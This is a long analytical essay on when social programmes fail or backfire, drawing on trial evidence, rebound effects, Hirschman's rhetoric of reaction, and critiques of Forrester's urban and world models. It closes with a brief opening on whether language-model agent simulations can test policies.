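A small programme can have a real effect that a trial is too small to detect. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated that the trials they reviewed had, on average, only a 23% chance of detecting a gain of 0.06 standard deviations. If a trial of average precision found no difference, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.15 standard deviations to a gain of 0.15. For comparison, American pupils' reading improves by about 0.23 standard deviations between the fifth and sixth grades. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis classed 40% of the trials as uninformative, meaning that the results could not distinguish a useful programme from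 a useless one. The Education Endowment Foundation pointed out in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* that this count used only each trial's headline result on attainment.

The trials could miss harm just as easily. If 14 of the 141 programmes lowered attainment by 0.06, only about three would appear significantly harmful, given the same 23% chance of detection. The four harmful results are consistent with chance alone, but also with a tenth of the programmes doing slight harm.

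Stevenson accepts that a single weak trial proves little, but she argues that many null results together are informative. If every crime programme worked and each trial had a 40% chance of detecting the effect, about 40% of the trials should have succeeded. Only 24% did, which is good evidence that not every programme works. But about 24% of the trials would also have succeeded if 57% of the programmes worked and the rest did nothing. If each trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the same result would imply that 28% of the programmes worked. Her evidence is therefore consistent with quite different shares of programmes working, even before allowing for unpublished failures.

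Her examples of failed replication are more persuasive. Project HOPE in Hawaii gave people a short, immediate jail stay when they broke the terms of their probation. After a trial found large reductions in drug use and time in jail, the approach spread to about 160 places. Further trials at several sites found no detectable benefit. An early trial in Minneapolis found that arresting people accused of domestic violence reduced repeat incidents, but only one of the six later trials found a significant benefit.

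Stevenson attributes such results partly to "stabilizing forces" that return people to the path they were already on. This resembles Forrester's policy resistance, but a null result alone doesn't show that such forces were at work, because the comparison group may have received something just as good. In the school trials, a null result usually meant a programme was no better than what other schools were already doing.

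### How journals distort the record

Academic journals tend to publish statistically significant results, so null results often remain unpublished. The average nudge in the journals raised the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in trials run by government nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos's *RCTs to scale* attributes about 70% of this difference to selective publication, made worse by small trials.

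Harmful results are also missing from the journals. If the nudges in the journals had done harm as often as those run by the government units, about four of the 74 would have been significantly harmful, but none was. A researcher whose reminder letter reduced vaccinations may have as much trouble publishing the result as one whose letter had no effect.

But selection can also exaggerate harm. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimated effect is large, so published harms are likely to be overestimates, as are published benefits. Surprising failures can also attract more attention than dull ones. Rossi also proposed a "Zinc Law", which holds that people evaluate only programmes that are likely to fail, because the value of the good ones is obvious. If he was right, collections of trials make social policy look worse than it is.

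### Two programmes that did harm

In the late 1970s a New Jersey prison became famous for Scared Straight, a programme in which inmates serving long sentences shouted at visiting teenagers about life inside to frighten them away from crime. Many other places copied it. In a trial of the original programme, James Finckenauer found that 41% of the participants committed new offences, compared with 11% of the teenagers who did not take part. The trial included only 81 teenagers, and the agencies that referred them did not fully follow the random assignment, so the size of this difference is unreliable.

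Anthony Petrosino, Carolyn Turpin-Petrosino and John Buehler later reviewed nine randomised trials of such visits, involving nearly 1,000 young people. In the seven trials with usable figures, the visits multiplied the odds of a new offence by about 1.7. If 40% of teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 53% would offend after one. The results are consistent enough to make this one of the best-supported cases of backfire in social policy, although they don't show why the visits did harm.

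The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study offered boys much gentler help. From 1939, counsellors in two Massachusetts cities visited boys at home about twice a month on average for around five years, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. The researchers had matched the boys in pairs by background and temperament, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair received help. The first evaluation found no clear effect on delinquency.

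Joan McCord traced the men 30 years after the programme ended, and about two-thirds of those who had received help said it had been good for them. But she found that the men who had received help had done worse than their partners on several measures. She later counted serious crime, early death, alcoholism and severe mental illness together as bad outcomes. In 64 of the 253 pairs, only the man who had received help had a bad outcome, and in 39, only his partner did. If the help made no difference, a split this uneven would happen about one time in fifty.

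This is fairly strong evidence of harm, but weaker than the evidence on Scared Straight. It comes from a single experiment, and McCord examined many outcomes, which made it more likely that some would look bad by chance. A 2019 study by Brandon Welsh and colleagues followed nearly all of the men into old age and found no difference in mortality. McCord suspected that the summer camps did harm by bringing troubled boys together, since boys who went more than once had especially bad outcomes. But the coin tosses didn't decide who went to camp, so this explanation is less secure than the overall comparison.

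### Programmes that repay their cost

Some large programmes have done far better than Rossi's law suggests. Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser compared 133 American policies in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (2020), dividing each policy's benefit to recipients by its net cost to the government. If a government spends $100 on a child's health care, which the family values at $100, and the child later pays $60 more in tax, the net cost is $40 and the ratio is 2.5. If the child pays at least $100 more in tax, the programme has paid for itself.

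Spending on the health and education of low-income children had the highest ratios, averaging over 5, and many of these programmes paid for themselves. Policies for adults mostly had ratios between 0.5 and 2. Recipients still gain something from a programme with a ratio of 0.5, so a ratio that low doesn't mean the programme backfired.

These results are compatible with the many null results from school trials. Those trials mostly added a new teaching method or some tutoring to pupils' existing education, and measured the effect on tests soon afterwards. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser included major expansions of health insurance and college aid, and could count earnings decades later. But they relied on published estimates, many of them from natural experiments rather than trials, so selective publication may have inflated the returns.

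### When other people pay for the gain

Forrester could object that a trial compares people within a system, while he was concerned with how the whole system responds. If a programme helps some people by making others worse off, an ordinary trial can make a transfer look like a gain.

Suppose a town has 100 jobseekers and a programme helps 50 of them. Of those 50, 30 find work, compared with 20 of the other 50. Researchers running a trial would report ten extra jobs. But in similar towns without the programme, 25 out of every 50 jobseekers find work. The programme therefore moved five jobs from the jobseekers it didn't help to those it did and created none, so its offset share is 1.

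In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon and colleagues used an experiment in France to test whether helping some people find work makes it harder for others. In each of 235 local job markets, they randomly chose what share of eligible young graduates would be offered help, from none to all, and then randomly chose which graduates. After eight months, the selected graduates were more likely to have a stable job than others in the same area. But part of this gain came at the expense of graduates who were not selected, especially where jobs were scarce, and the gain soon faded. Overall, the programme had very little net benefit.

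This supports Forrester's view that helping some people compete for scarce jobs can hurt their rivals, but an experiment in Kenya showed the opposite effect. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Dennis Egger and colleagues, 2022) reports on one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. A charity made the payments in randomly chosen villages, and the researchers also varied how many villages in an area received money. The payments amounted to over 15% of the local economy. Recipients spent much of the money nearby, so businesses earned more, and households that had received nothing also became better off. Prices hardly rose, and each dollar increased local economic activity by an estimated $2.50.

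The offset share in Kenya was below zero because the system's responses added to the gain. However, the money came from outside, so the estimate doesn't include the cost of raising the same sum in taxes. The experiment also can't show what happens after several decades.

*Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of policing and other measures aimed at particular places. It found that most of these measures reduced crime without substantially displacing it to nearby areas, though the effects were modest to moderate. Vital City's *The Case for Optimism*, a reply to Stevenson, accepts part of her warning but argues that trials have made a big difference.

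Short trials miss some backfires and some successes because both can take years to appear. The harm to the Cambridge-Somerville boys appeared decades after an evaluation that found little effect, and early studies of Moving to Opportunity could not have detected the children's later earnings gains.

### Energy savings and safer cars

Energy economists measure the offset share directly and call it the *rebound effect*. Suppose a new car uses half as much fuel per kilometre, and its owner drives 20% further because driving is cheaper. Fuel use falls from 100 litres to 60 instead of 50. The extra driving offsets 10 of the expected 50 litres of savings, so the rebound is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2.

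*Empirical Estimates of the Direct Rebound Effect* (Steve Sorrell, John Dimitropoulos and Matt Sommerville, 2009) reviewed such estimates and concluded that, for household energy use in rich countries, the direct rebound usually cancels less than 30% of the expected saving. This excludes the energy used when people spend the money they save, for example on a flight, and the effects of lower energy prices on everyone else. *Energy Efficiency and Economy-wide Rebound Effects* (Paul Brockway and colleagues, 2021) concluded that all these responses together may cancel more than half of the expected saving. Estimates for whole economies depend heavily on models, so they are much less certain than those for a car or a boiler.

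Mexico helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with more efficient ones, in a programme that partly succeeded and partly backfired. In *Cash for Coolers* (2014), Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler found that new refrigerators cut a household's electricity use by about 8%, roughly a quarter of what planners had predicted. Some of the shortfall was probably due to bad forecasting rather than rebound. New air conditioners increased electricity use, so as an energy policy that part of the programme backfired, although the households presumably enjoyed cooler homes.

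Forrester's claim that safer cars lead to faster driving and little change in deaths has had less support. The economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without the required safety equipment, but Peltzman estimated that drivers' responses, known as *risk compensation*, had cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

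Alma Cohen and Liran Einav had better data on how many people wore seat belts. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), they found that belts reduced total deaths, and they found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. The reduction was much smaller than the government had claimed, but this doesn't prove that careless driving offset part of the benefit, because the government's forecast may have been too high.

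### How firm is the ranking?

Null results are the most common outcome in the trials of school and crime programmes, and clear backfires are rare. It is harder to tell how common partial offset is, because a trial usually measures only the net effect after people have responded. If a programme raises employment by 3%, the trial doesn't show whether the gain would have been 3% or 10% without those responses. Partial offset is common in energy, where it is called rebound and researchers can estimate the intended gain separately. But they study rebound because they expect it, so energy may not be typical.

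The evidence that social programmes do nothing more often than they backfire is fairly strong for small programmes that researchers can assign at random, but much weaker for the policies Forrester cared about most. Nobody has randomly assigned cities to receive fifty years of low-income housing, and a programme large enough to change a city's migration or land use may have effects that researchers cannot predict from trials of reminder letters and reading schemes. The low rate of harm in those trials is still a better starting guess than Forrester's range of "neutral" to "highly detrimental", but evidence about the particular policy should change that guess substantially.

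## When is "it will backfire" a sound argument?

"It will backfire" is a sound argument when the person making it can explain how the policy would cause harm and show that the harm would exceed the benefit. Critics have used the argument against major reforms for more than two hundred years, often without doing either. That history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that critics are wrong about any particular policy. Reformers make the same kind of claim.

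### Three standard objections

Albert Hirschman, an economist born in Berlin, collected arguments against reform from the French Revolution to the 1980s. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, sorted them into three theses, which he developed in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. The examples below come from Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*:

| Thesis | Objection to a reform | Example | Offset share |
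|---|---|---|---|
| Perversity | It will worsen the very problem it targets | A higher minimum wage deepens poverty, because employers hire fewer poor workers | Above 1 |
| Futility | It will make no real difference | Background checks on gun buyers don't reduce gun violence | 1, or no gain to offset |
| Jeopardy | It will endanger something else of value | A mask mandate threatens personal freedom | Any, since the harm lies outside the policy's goal |

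Hirschman found the perversity thesis in arguments against civil rights, wider voting rights and the welfare state. In 1790 the British politician Edmund Burke predicted that the French Revolution would end in rule by "an ignoble oligarchy". In 1895 Gustave Le Bon, a French writer on crowd psychology, argued that democracy would turn into rule by bureaucrats, because parliaments would keep passing laws to protect liberty and equality. In 1984 Charles Murray, an American critic of welfare, wrote that the country had tried to provide more for the poor and "produced more poor instead".

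This repetition made Hirschman suspicious. If critics predict that every reform will have the opposite of its intended effect, they are probably not basing the prediction on the details of each reform. He had met such a claim in Colombia, where a 1936 law was supposed to turn tenant farmers into owners. Most local accounts said that it had only made landowners evict their tenants. When Hirschman checked the historical record, he concluded that the law had achieved several useful things.

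He also thought that real backfires should be uncommon. Some unintended effects are welcome, and some policies have hardly any. For example, people don't blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. More often, people's responses cancel only part of the gain. A country that devalues its currency to improve its trade balance may lose some of the benefit to inflation, but probably not all of it. Governments can also notice a harmful policy and correct it.

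Randomised trials are consistent with Hirschman's view that backfires are rare. But his point that policymakers notice and correct them works best when the harm is quick and visible. The managers who kept rushing late orders saw an immediate benefit each time, so they learned to continue. Hirschman's collection of examples also starts with a striking success for the perversity thesis, because Burke foresaw much of the violence and dictatorship that followed the French Revolution. The German writer Adam Müller later made the mistake of turning this one case into a law that people who try to free themselves without religion always end up in deeper slavery.

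### Harmful or merely useless?

The perversity and futility arguments can't both be true of the same outcome. If welfare payments create poverty, they must strongly affect how people live, which anyone who calls them futile denies. Hirschman observed that the two arguments therefore usually come from different critics.

A critic can consistently argue both that a policy does little and that it backfires, if each claim is about a different effect. In 2022, the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued that nudges have little effect on social problems and also draw support away from larger reforms that would work.

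Suppose that sending households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours' saves 2 units of energy, while a carbon tax would save 40. If the reports reduce the chance of passing the tax from 50% to 40%, the expected saving from the tax falls by 4 units, so the reports do more harm than good. If they reduce the chance by only one percentage point, the expected loss is 0.4 units and the reports are still worth sending.

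Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges, remarks that part of Chater and Loewenstein's argument could have come directly from Hirschman's book. The resemblance is real, but we can't use it to work out whether nudges reduce support for larger reforms, or by how much.

### From the Poor Law to American welfare reform

The perversity thesis has been used longest against help for the poor. From 1795 the Speenhamland system in England supplemented low wages, particularly on farms. Its critics said that it encouraged idleness and so produced the poverty it was supposed to relieve. In 1834 Parliament passed a new Poor Law that made the workhouse the only form of public assistance. Workhouses separated inmates from their families and made them wear special clothes, to deter anyone who could manage without help.

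*In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, by Block and Somers, drew on four decades of historical research and concluded that the Speenhamland policies could not have had the effects critics blamed on them. According to Boston Review's *The Power of Market Fundamentalism*, a review of their later work, the official report behind the new law had presented an agricultural downturn as a lesson in the dangers of interfering with markets. A downturn makes more people poor, so more claim relief. Poverty and relief would therefore rise together even if relief was reducing poverty.

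The economist Thomas Malthus was alarmed that poverty kept increasing despite what he considered generous relief. *Removing social support is necessary to compel the poor to work* (2014) recounts that others at the time blamed the loss of work in farming and rural crafts. It also cites Somers and Block, who define the perversity thesis as the claim that help for the unemployed "always" creates more poverty. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, but the narrower claim that a particular benefit leaves its recipients poorer is harder to dismiss.

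The new law was so harsh that, in Hirschman's view, it discredited the perversity argument against welfare for a long time. The argument later came back. Block and Somers say that the story of Speenhamland influenced the debate that led the US Congress to end poor families' entitlement to assistance in 1996. If their account of Speenhamland is right, opponents of welfare lost a famous example. That doesn't settle whether American welfare payments reduced work in the 1990s. They could have, since rent vouchers in Chicago did. But the payments would have backfired only if they reduced families' earnings by more than the families received.

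American politicians now often describe such effects as "unintended consequences". Faust (2025), in *From Invisible Hands to Perversity*, found the phrase more than a thousand times in public statements in each of the two Congresses between 2007 and 2010, compared with fewer than a hundred per Congress up to the 1990s. The name is odd because the speakers claim to predict these effects in detail. When Congress debated limits on credit-card charges, opponents said that lenders would stop serving people with poor credit scores. Both parties used the phrase, though Faust thinks conservatives and business groups used it most consistently against progressive reforms. Her count doesn't measure how many of the predictions came true.

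### Where does Forrester fit?

Hirschman named Forrester among those who revived the perversity thesis. He called Forrester's 1971 essay a good example of "intellectual terrorism", because Forrester first tells readers that they can't understand society and then tells them that well-meant programmes do harm. Hirschman summarised the essay's message as "any human attempt to improve society only makes matters worse".

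Hirschman's summary is unfair, although Forrester gave him some grounds for it. Forrester wrote that if people were malicious and wanted to create slums and trap the poor in them, they "could do little better than follow the present policies". But he also wrote that programmes cause the reverse of the desired result "at times", and he thought good models could lead to far better laws. His list of harmful policies also included highway spending and government loans for suburban housing, which he blamed for helping richer people abandon the city.

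Forrester's reasoning differs from the usual free-market argument that policies backfire. Faust connects that argument with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought markets produce a beneficial order that no planner could improve on. Forrester thought social systems tend towards poor performance and wanted governments to intervene at different points in those systems.

Many libertarians welcomed Forrester's conclusions anyway. When the libertarian magazine *Reason* reprinted his essay in 1971, its editors admitted that it didn't rest on libertarian values but called it extremely significant. They said antipoverty officials and city planners had denounced him. In a review for *Reason*, William Patterson reported that liberals had "damned" *Urban Dynamics* for questioning their programmes, while some libertarians championed it because it seemed to support what they already believed. He warned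 these readers to learn the model's assumptions before using its results.

Some opponents were just as quick to judge the model by its conclusions. In a 1989 talk that *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* reproduces at length, Forrester recalled an MIT professor of social science telling him that the results were unacceptable whether they were right or wrong.

Forrester claimed that some of his strongest support came from the people closest to the problems. His main example in the talk was a New York city official from Harlem who attended a course at MIT soon after the book came out. On Monday the official called the proposals immoral and said that Harlem didn't have too much housing. By the end of the week he had asked for another session and shown Forrester a report on empty homes across New York. Frazier also cites Eugene Callender, a black civic leader in New York, who said that he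 had been extremely hostile at first but came to admire the work.

These changes of mind suggest that the argument could persuade people who didn't want to believe it, but they don't show that residents of poor areas generally agreed. Both men were leaders, not tenants whose homes the city might demolish. Forrester also said that people needed three to five hours to understand the argument and would have walked out sooner if they weren't a captive audience. The empty homes are ambiguous evidence too, since some may have been unfit to live in.

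### A repeated argument can still be true

Suppose 5 of every 100 reforms backfire, which is roughly the highest rate of clear harm in the collections of small trials. A critic who warns against all 100 will be right five times, but their warning adds no information, so the chance of a backfire remains 5%. If another critic warns against only 14 reforms, including 4 of the 5 that backfire, their warning raises the chance to 29% (4 ÷ 14).

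Hirschman's history shows that many opponents of reform have resembled the first critic. We can therefore ignore a routine warning, but it isn't evidence that the reform is safe. Hirschman also suspected that people enjoy exposing the folly of reformers, and Sunstein suggests that people believe reforms will fail because they want them to fail. Both may be right about the motives, but critics with these motives can still have good evidence.

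Hirschman accepted that anyone out of power may use these arguments. His 1991 book also examined progressives' habits. According to *How to Strangle Democracy While Pretending to Engage in It* (2022), he thought their most powerful argument was that disaster is imminent. He compared the claim to have history on one's side with the older claim to have God on one's side.

Reformers predict backfires too. Some argue that prison makes people more likely to commit crimes after release, or that wider roads make traffic worse. The evidence from American cities mostly shows that new traffic cancels the benefit of wider roads, so campaigners who say widening increases congestion are usually claiming too much.

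Sunstein describes a more precise claim by Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, that automatic enrolment in pensions can reduce average saving because employers often set a low contribution, such as 3% of pay. Suppose a firm has 100 workers on equal salaries, and 60 of them would join voluntarily and save 7%. Average saving across the workforce would be 4.2% of pay. With automatic enrolment, 90 join, but 60 of them stay at 3% and only 30 choose 7%. Average saving drops to 3.9%, although more people have pensions.

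Bubb and Pildes preferred compulsory saving. But in this example the employer could also keep automatic enrolment and raise the standard contribution to 6%. If nobody changed their behaviour in response, average saving would rise to 5.7%. So even when a policy does backfire, that may be a reason to repair it rather than abandon it.

### How to test a backfire claim

Suppose a state raises its minimum wage from $10 to $11 an hour. The law affects 1,000 people, who each work 2,000 hours a year. If nobody loses work, their total pay rises from $20 million to $22 million. An opponent says that the law will reduce their total pay. To make this a sound argument, the opponent should:

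1. Name the feedback loop. Here, higher wages lead employers to cut jobs, which reduces the pay that the law was supposed to raise.
2. Estimate its size against the intended gain. Each lost job removes $22,000, so total pay falls below its old level only if at least 91 of the 1,000 jobs disappear. Losing 30 jobs would undo $660,000 of the $2 million gain, an offset share of 0.33.
3. Give a time span. A restaurant can cut jobs within months, while a factory may take several years to move.
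4. Say what would refute the claim. The opponent might accept defeat if, after three years, a comparison with similar states shows that the law has cost fewer than 91 jobs.
5. Compare the alternatives by the same standard. The state could supplement low pay from taxes instead, but employers might then offer lower wages. Leaving the law unchanged also has costs for low-paid workers.

If 30 people lose their jobs, the opponent still has a serious objection, because those people may be much worse off. But the objection is then that some people lose from a policy that raised total pay, and a different policy might compensate them.

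Forrester's housing claim meets the first and third requirements, since he named the loops and simulated fifty years. But he guessed the strength of the loops, and nobody has yet compared migration between cities in a way that could refute him. He tested the alternatives in the same model, although by his standard a city could improve just because poor people left. His argument justifies watching for migration and protecting sites for employers in a crowded city, but not refusing to build low-income homes where people need them.

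## Should experts with models decide if intuition is unreliable?

Unreliable intuition is a good reason to test policies on models, but not to let modellers decide. Letting them decide would require evidence that their advice turns out better than the judgement it replaces, which Forrester's record on world population doesn't provide. Even with a good model, people have to check the assumptions and choose the goals.

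### The missing premise

According to Wood (2012), in *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974*, *Urban Dynamics* caused a scandal because it implied that only experts in Forrester's own method should decide a city's future. Forrester started from the claim that people misjudge what their own mental models imply, while a computer does not. Laboratory experiments support him where stocks and delays are involved, but to conclude that modellers should decide policy, one must also show that they choose better policies. If legislators picked the better of two policies 60% of the time and modellers did so 50% of the time, handing the choice to modellers would make things worse, even though legislators make plenty of mistakes.

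Forrester never said outright that experts with models should decide. In 1971 he compared social models to the tests engineers run before a moon flight, which find weaknesses but don't guarantee success. He thought almost anyone could understand the language of a computer model, and he expected the research to reach secondary schools within one or two decades. By 2007, as Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues report, he was arguing that modellers must win public support before they can hope to influence governments.

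Still, Forrester's argument lets a modeller treat a voter's dislike of advice based on a model as one more example of bad intuition. The voter then needs some way to show that the model is wrong.

### Why officials listened

American officials were already looking for this kind of expertise. In the 1950s RAND developed systems analysis, a way of comparing the costs and risks of military decisions. The government began applying it to social policy in the 1960s. Robert Weaver, HUD's first secretary, wanted a "whole new order of urban experts". MIT set up its Urban Systems Laboratory in 1968 with money from the Ford Foundation, and Forrester ran his city model on the laboratory's new IBM computer.

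The diagrams in *Urban Dynamics* also made the model look authoritative. They showed a whole city on one page, using the same rectangle for every stock and the same valve symbol for every flow. A reader could follow the arrows without knowing how to program. But the equations that set the strength of each link were elsewhere in the book, so a reader couldn't tell from the diagrams which links were bold guesses and which were safe ones.

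Politics helped too. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, President Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, wrote to Forrester in February 1969 to praise the book and circulated it in the White House. Wood suspects Moynihan cared more about the conclusions than how Forrester reached them, because the administration wanted to discredit the previous government's social programmes.

This standing helped Forrester's group win a grant from HUD, but it didn't win over HUD's advisory committee. Alfeld recalls that the mainframe was an obstacle because committee members couldn't test their own hypotheses on it and wouldn't rely on his group to interpret the model for them. The sociologist Paul Starr later had a similar worry about *SimCity*, a 1989 computer game that drew on Forrester's theories. He called its code an "unreachable black box", according to the history site Bunk.

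Forrester's way of presenting results made them harder to question. Modellers often publish sensitivity tests, which vary an uncertain number to see whether the result changes. Richardson, in *What Jay Didn't Tell Us*, points out that Forrester instead described such runs as stories about the real world. For example, he presented a cut in resource use as a possible advance in technology. Richardson recommends this as a way to hold readers' attention, with the technical detail in an appendix. But anyone deciding whether to trust a model also needs to know which guesses could change the advice if they are wrong.

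The political scientist Ida Hoos, whom Wood quotes, argued that Forrester also relied on intuition when he chose between policies, because he gave no basis for judging them. The Urban Systems Laboratory closed in 1974 for lack of money. By then its director, Charles Miller, had conceded that urban problems were not the kind experts would solve.

### A halt to population growth by 2020

Forrester's model of the world is old enough that we can compare it with later events. He prepared it for a conference in July 1970 with the Club of Rome, a private group of about 50 people concerned with global problems. Hayes (2012) says that he sketched it on a flight home and had a working version a few weeks later. Its five stocks were population, capital, natural resources, pollution and the share of capital devoted to agriculture. The simulation began in 1900, and Forrester adjusted it to pass through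 the conditions of 1970, so its match with that year did not test the model's accuracy.

His 1971 essay describes what happened when he changed the model's normal rates from 1970 onwards:

| Change in 1970 | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| None | Falling quality of life halts population growth by 2020; population then gradually declines |
| Resource use cut by 75% | Population peaks in 2030, then pollution reduces it to a sixth of the peak within 20 years |
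| Investment raised by 20% | Pollution crisis before resources run out |
| Investment raised by 20%, birth rate halved | Population falls, then rises again as life improves, until a pollution crisis |
| Investment cut by 40%, food production by 20%, births and pollution by 50%, resource use by 75% | Stable population; quality of life about 50% higher |

The fourth run led Forrester to warn that birth control programmes might largely defeat themselves. If they succeeded at first, living conditions would improve, which would encourage more births and make the problem seem less urgent.

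By United Nations estimates, world population instead grew from about 3.7 billion in 1970 to 7.8 billion in 2020, and was still growing by nearly 1% a year. People were living much longer. The average number of children per woman fell from almost five in 1970 to about 2.3 in 2020. In South Korea it fell from about 4.5 to below 1 while the country became rich, the opposite of the rebound in Forrester's model.

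The fall in fertility is strong evidence against Forrester's reason for expecting birth control programmes to fail. It doesn't prove that the programmes worked, because fertility also fell steeply in Brazil, where the government had no national programme to reduce it.

Forrester called the model simple and its results preliminary, and said its assumptions needed more thorough research. He presented the halt by 2020 as part of one of several possible futures, and wrote only that birth control "may largely fail".

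But he also drew advice from these runs. He suggested that poor countries might be unwise to industrialise along Western lines, and the stable future in the last row needed less investment and less emphasis on food, cuts he called counterintuitive. Over the next fifty years, countries such as South Korea did much better by following the intuition that poor people need more industry and more food. Environmental damage could still prove part of his warning right. One model can't discredit all modelling, but this case shows that a modeller's surprising advice can be worse than common sense.

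### Nordhaus and *The Limits to Growth*

The Yale economist William Nordhaus blamed the model's assumptions. In an interview in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), he said that Forrester assumed population grows faster as people get richer, although almost every empirical study had found the opposite. When Nordhaus changed this assumption in a simplified version of the model, the results were completely different.

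He also objected that the model had no technological progress and no prices. Past studies had found that output per unit of input rose by 1.5–3% a year. If that continued for fifty years, the same labour, land, capital and resources would produce two to four times as much. Without prices, nothing in the model prompted firms to use less of a resource as it became scarce.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) responded in *The debate on World dynamics*. One fair defence of the model is that its birth rate depends on several conditions at once, so data on income alone can't test a single link. But that doesn't justify the run in which better living conditions make population rise again.

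Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows led the team that developed the world model further for the Club of Rome. Their 1972 book, *The Limits to Growth*, warned that if trends continued, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a sudden decline in population and industry. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) examined the team's updated model. In the model's baseline, food production per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40% over the next three decades, while industrial output per person peaked around 2010. Food production per person actually rose over those decades, and industrial output per person was higher in the early 2020s than in 2010. The baseline also had population peaking around 2035, which nobody can check yet.

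Some later comparisons were more favorable. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data were close to the 1972 book's standard scenario, which ends in collapse. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that recent data best fitted two scenarios from a later version of the model, only one of which ended in collapse. This support is weaker than it seems, because a predicted collapse can be properly tested only after its turning point, and the scenarios mostly show continued growth over the years that Turner and Herrington could check. Simply extending the trends of 1970 would have matched much of the same data.

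Outsiders also struggled to find out what was in the model. Nordhaus found no published description of the 1992 equations and had to extract them from a computer program the team supplied. The book claimed that industrial output of $350 per person could provide the material comforts of Europe. Nordhaus thought this was too low by a factor of 58. Meadows told him the figure meant consumer goods at 1968 prices, which cut the discrepancy to a factor of 11. The team did share its program, which nobody can do with a mental model. But if a leading economist can't tell what a quantity means, few citizens could challenge it. In a 1975 RAND paper, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated their model's suitability for policy.

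### Size, definitions and knowledge

Other critics doubted that anyone could model society well enough to guide policy. The planner Douglass Lee argued in his 1973 article "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" that big urban models were expensive, needed too much data and were too complicated for people to understand their results. He also argued that they were too coarse to answer planners' questions. He recommended starting with a particular problem and building the simplest model that would help.

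Computing has since become cheap, but that resolves only his complaint about cost. Many system dynamicists now agree with him about size. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues recommend models with a few stocks and at most seven or eight major feedback loops. A small model is easier to challenge, though it isn't necessarily more accurate.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), called social problems "wicked" because people don't agree on what the problem is. Poverty might be a lack of jobs, skills, housing or money, and each definition implies a different remedy. They added that every attempt at a solution changes people's lives, so planners can't experiment freely. Forrester has a good reply to this last point, since mistakes in a simulation don't harm a real city. But he had to define the city's problem before he could write any equations, and his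 definition contained the hidden goals that Kadanoff criticised.

Friedrich Hayek used his 1974 Nobel lecture, "The Pretence of Knowledge", to argue that nobody can collect all the facts that determine events in a complex society. He cited the publicity for *The Limits to Growth* as a worrying use of the prestige of science. Hayek accepted that scientists could predict general patterns, though not particular events. By that standard, Forrester was entitled to say that growth on limited land eventually slows, but not to name the decade or the effect of a 20% change in investment. Hayek's followers should accept the same limit, because anyone who says that a city will recover if the government leaves it alone is also making a prediction about a complex system.

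### Modelling with the people affected

System dynamicists developed an alternative called group model building, in which the people involved in a problem help build the model. Participants describe how their part of the system works, argue about how the parts are linked and choose which policies to test. This brings in local knowledge and exposes disagreements about the problem that a lone modeller might miss.

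Concord, the suburb that limited its housing, was an early example. Alfeld met residents every two weeks and began with models of only two stocks. The residents would accept narrow roads, congested shops and few town services in return for good schools, woodland, reasonable taxes and affordable homes for their children. The models suggested that affordable housing would bring rapid growth, so the residents couldn't have everything they wanted, and they gave up the affordable homes.

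The modeller pointed out a conflict and let residents choose, which is better than having experts decide. But the group consisted of influential residents, and the families the policy priced out had no say, so participation didn't make the decision fair to everyone it affected.

There is more evidence that group model building produces agreement than that it produces better decisions. Etiënne Rouwette, Jac Vennix and Theo van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases in 2002. Most reports were positive about what participants had learned or agreed on, but few compared the participants with groups that worked on the same problem without a model. People may agree more after any series of well-run meetings, and they can agree on a bad policy. A better test would randomly assign similar groups to build a model or hold ordinary discussions, then compare their forecasts with what happened.

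### What a model can settle

Suppose a city is considering 1,000 low-cost homes. Its council has several questions, and a model can answer only the first by itself:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| If 500 families move in and the homes take up business sites, how many jobs will there be per person? | Run the model |
| Would 500 families really move in? | Measure migration in similar cities |
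| Should the model include the rest of the country? | Decide whose welfare and which responses matter |
| Does a newcomer's better home justify a resident's longer search for work? | Make a political choice |

The third question is not purely technical, because the right boundary for a model may depend on who will use it. Richardson argues that a narrow boundary helped Forrester find policies that a city could carry out itself, and he reports that a 1975 version that included suburbs reached the same main conclusions. Kadanoff and Weinblatt widened the boundary to the whole nation and found that training could reduce poverty after all. A mayor might reasonably use Forrester's model, and a national government might use Kadanoff and Weinblatt's.

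A council can use modellers without handing them the decision if it asks them to publish their equations, state their forecasts in advance and let opponents run the model with their own assumptions. If the best policy changes when opponents enter a different migration rate, the council needs better data on migration. If it changes only when they give more weight to newcomers, better data won't end the disagreement, and the council has to vote.

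## Can simulated societies of language-model agents test policies better?

Simulated societies of language-model agents might eventually test policies better than Forrester's equations, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they do. They are appealing because a council unsure how many families new homes would attract could ask thousands of simulated families whether they would move. In tests that compare them with real people, language models are fairly good at predicting survey answers and ranking messages by persuasiveness. They are much less reliable at predicting the size of an effect or what people do when money is at stake, and a forecast for a city needs both.

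### From equations to individuals

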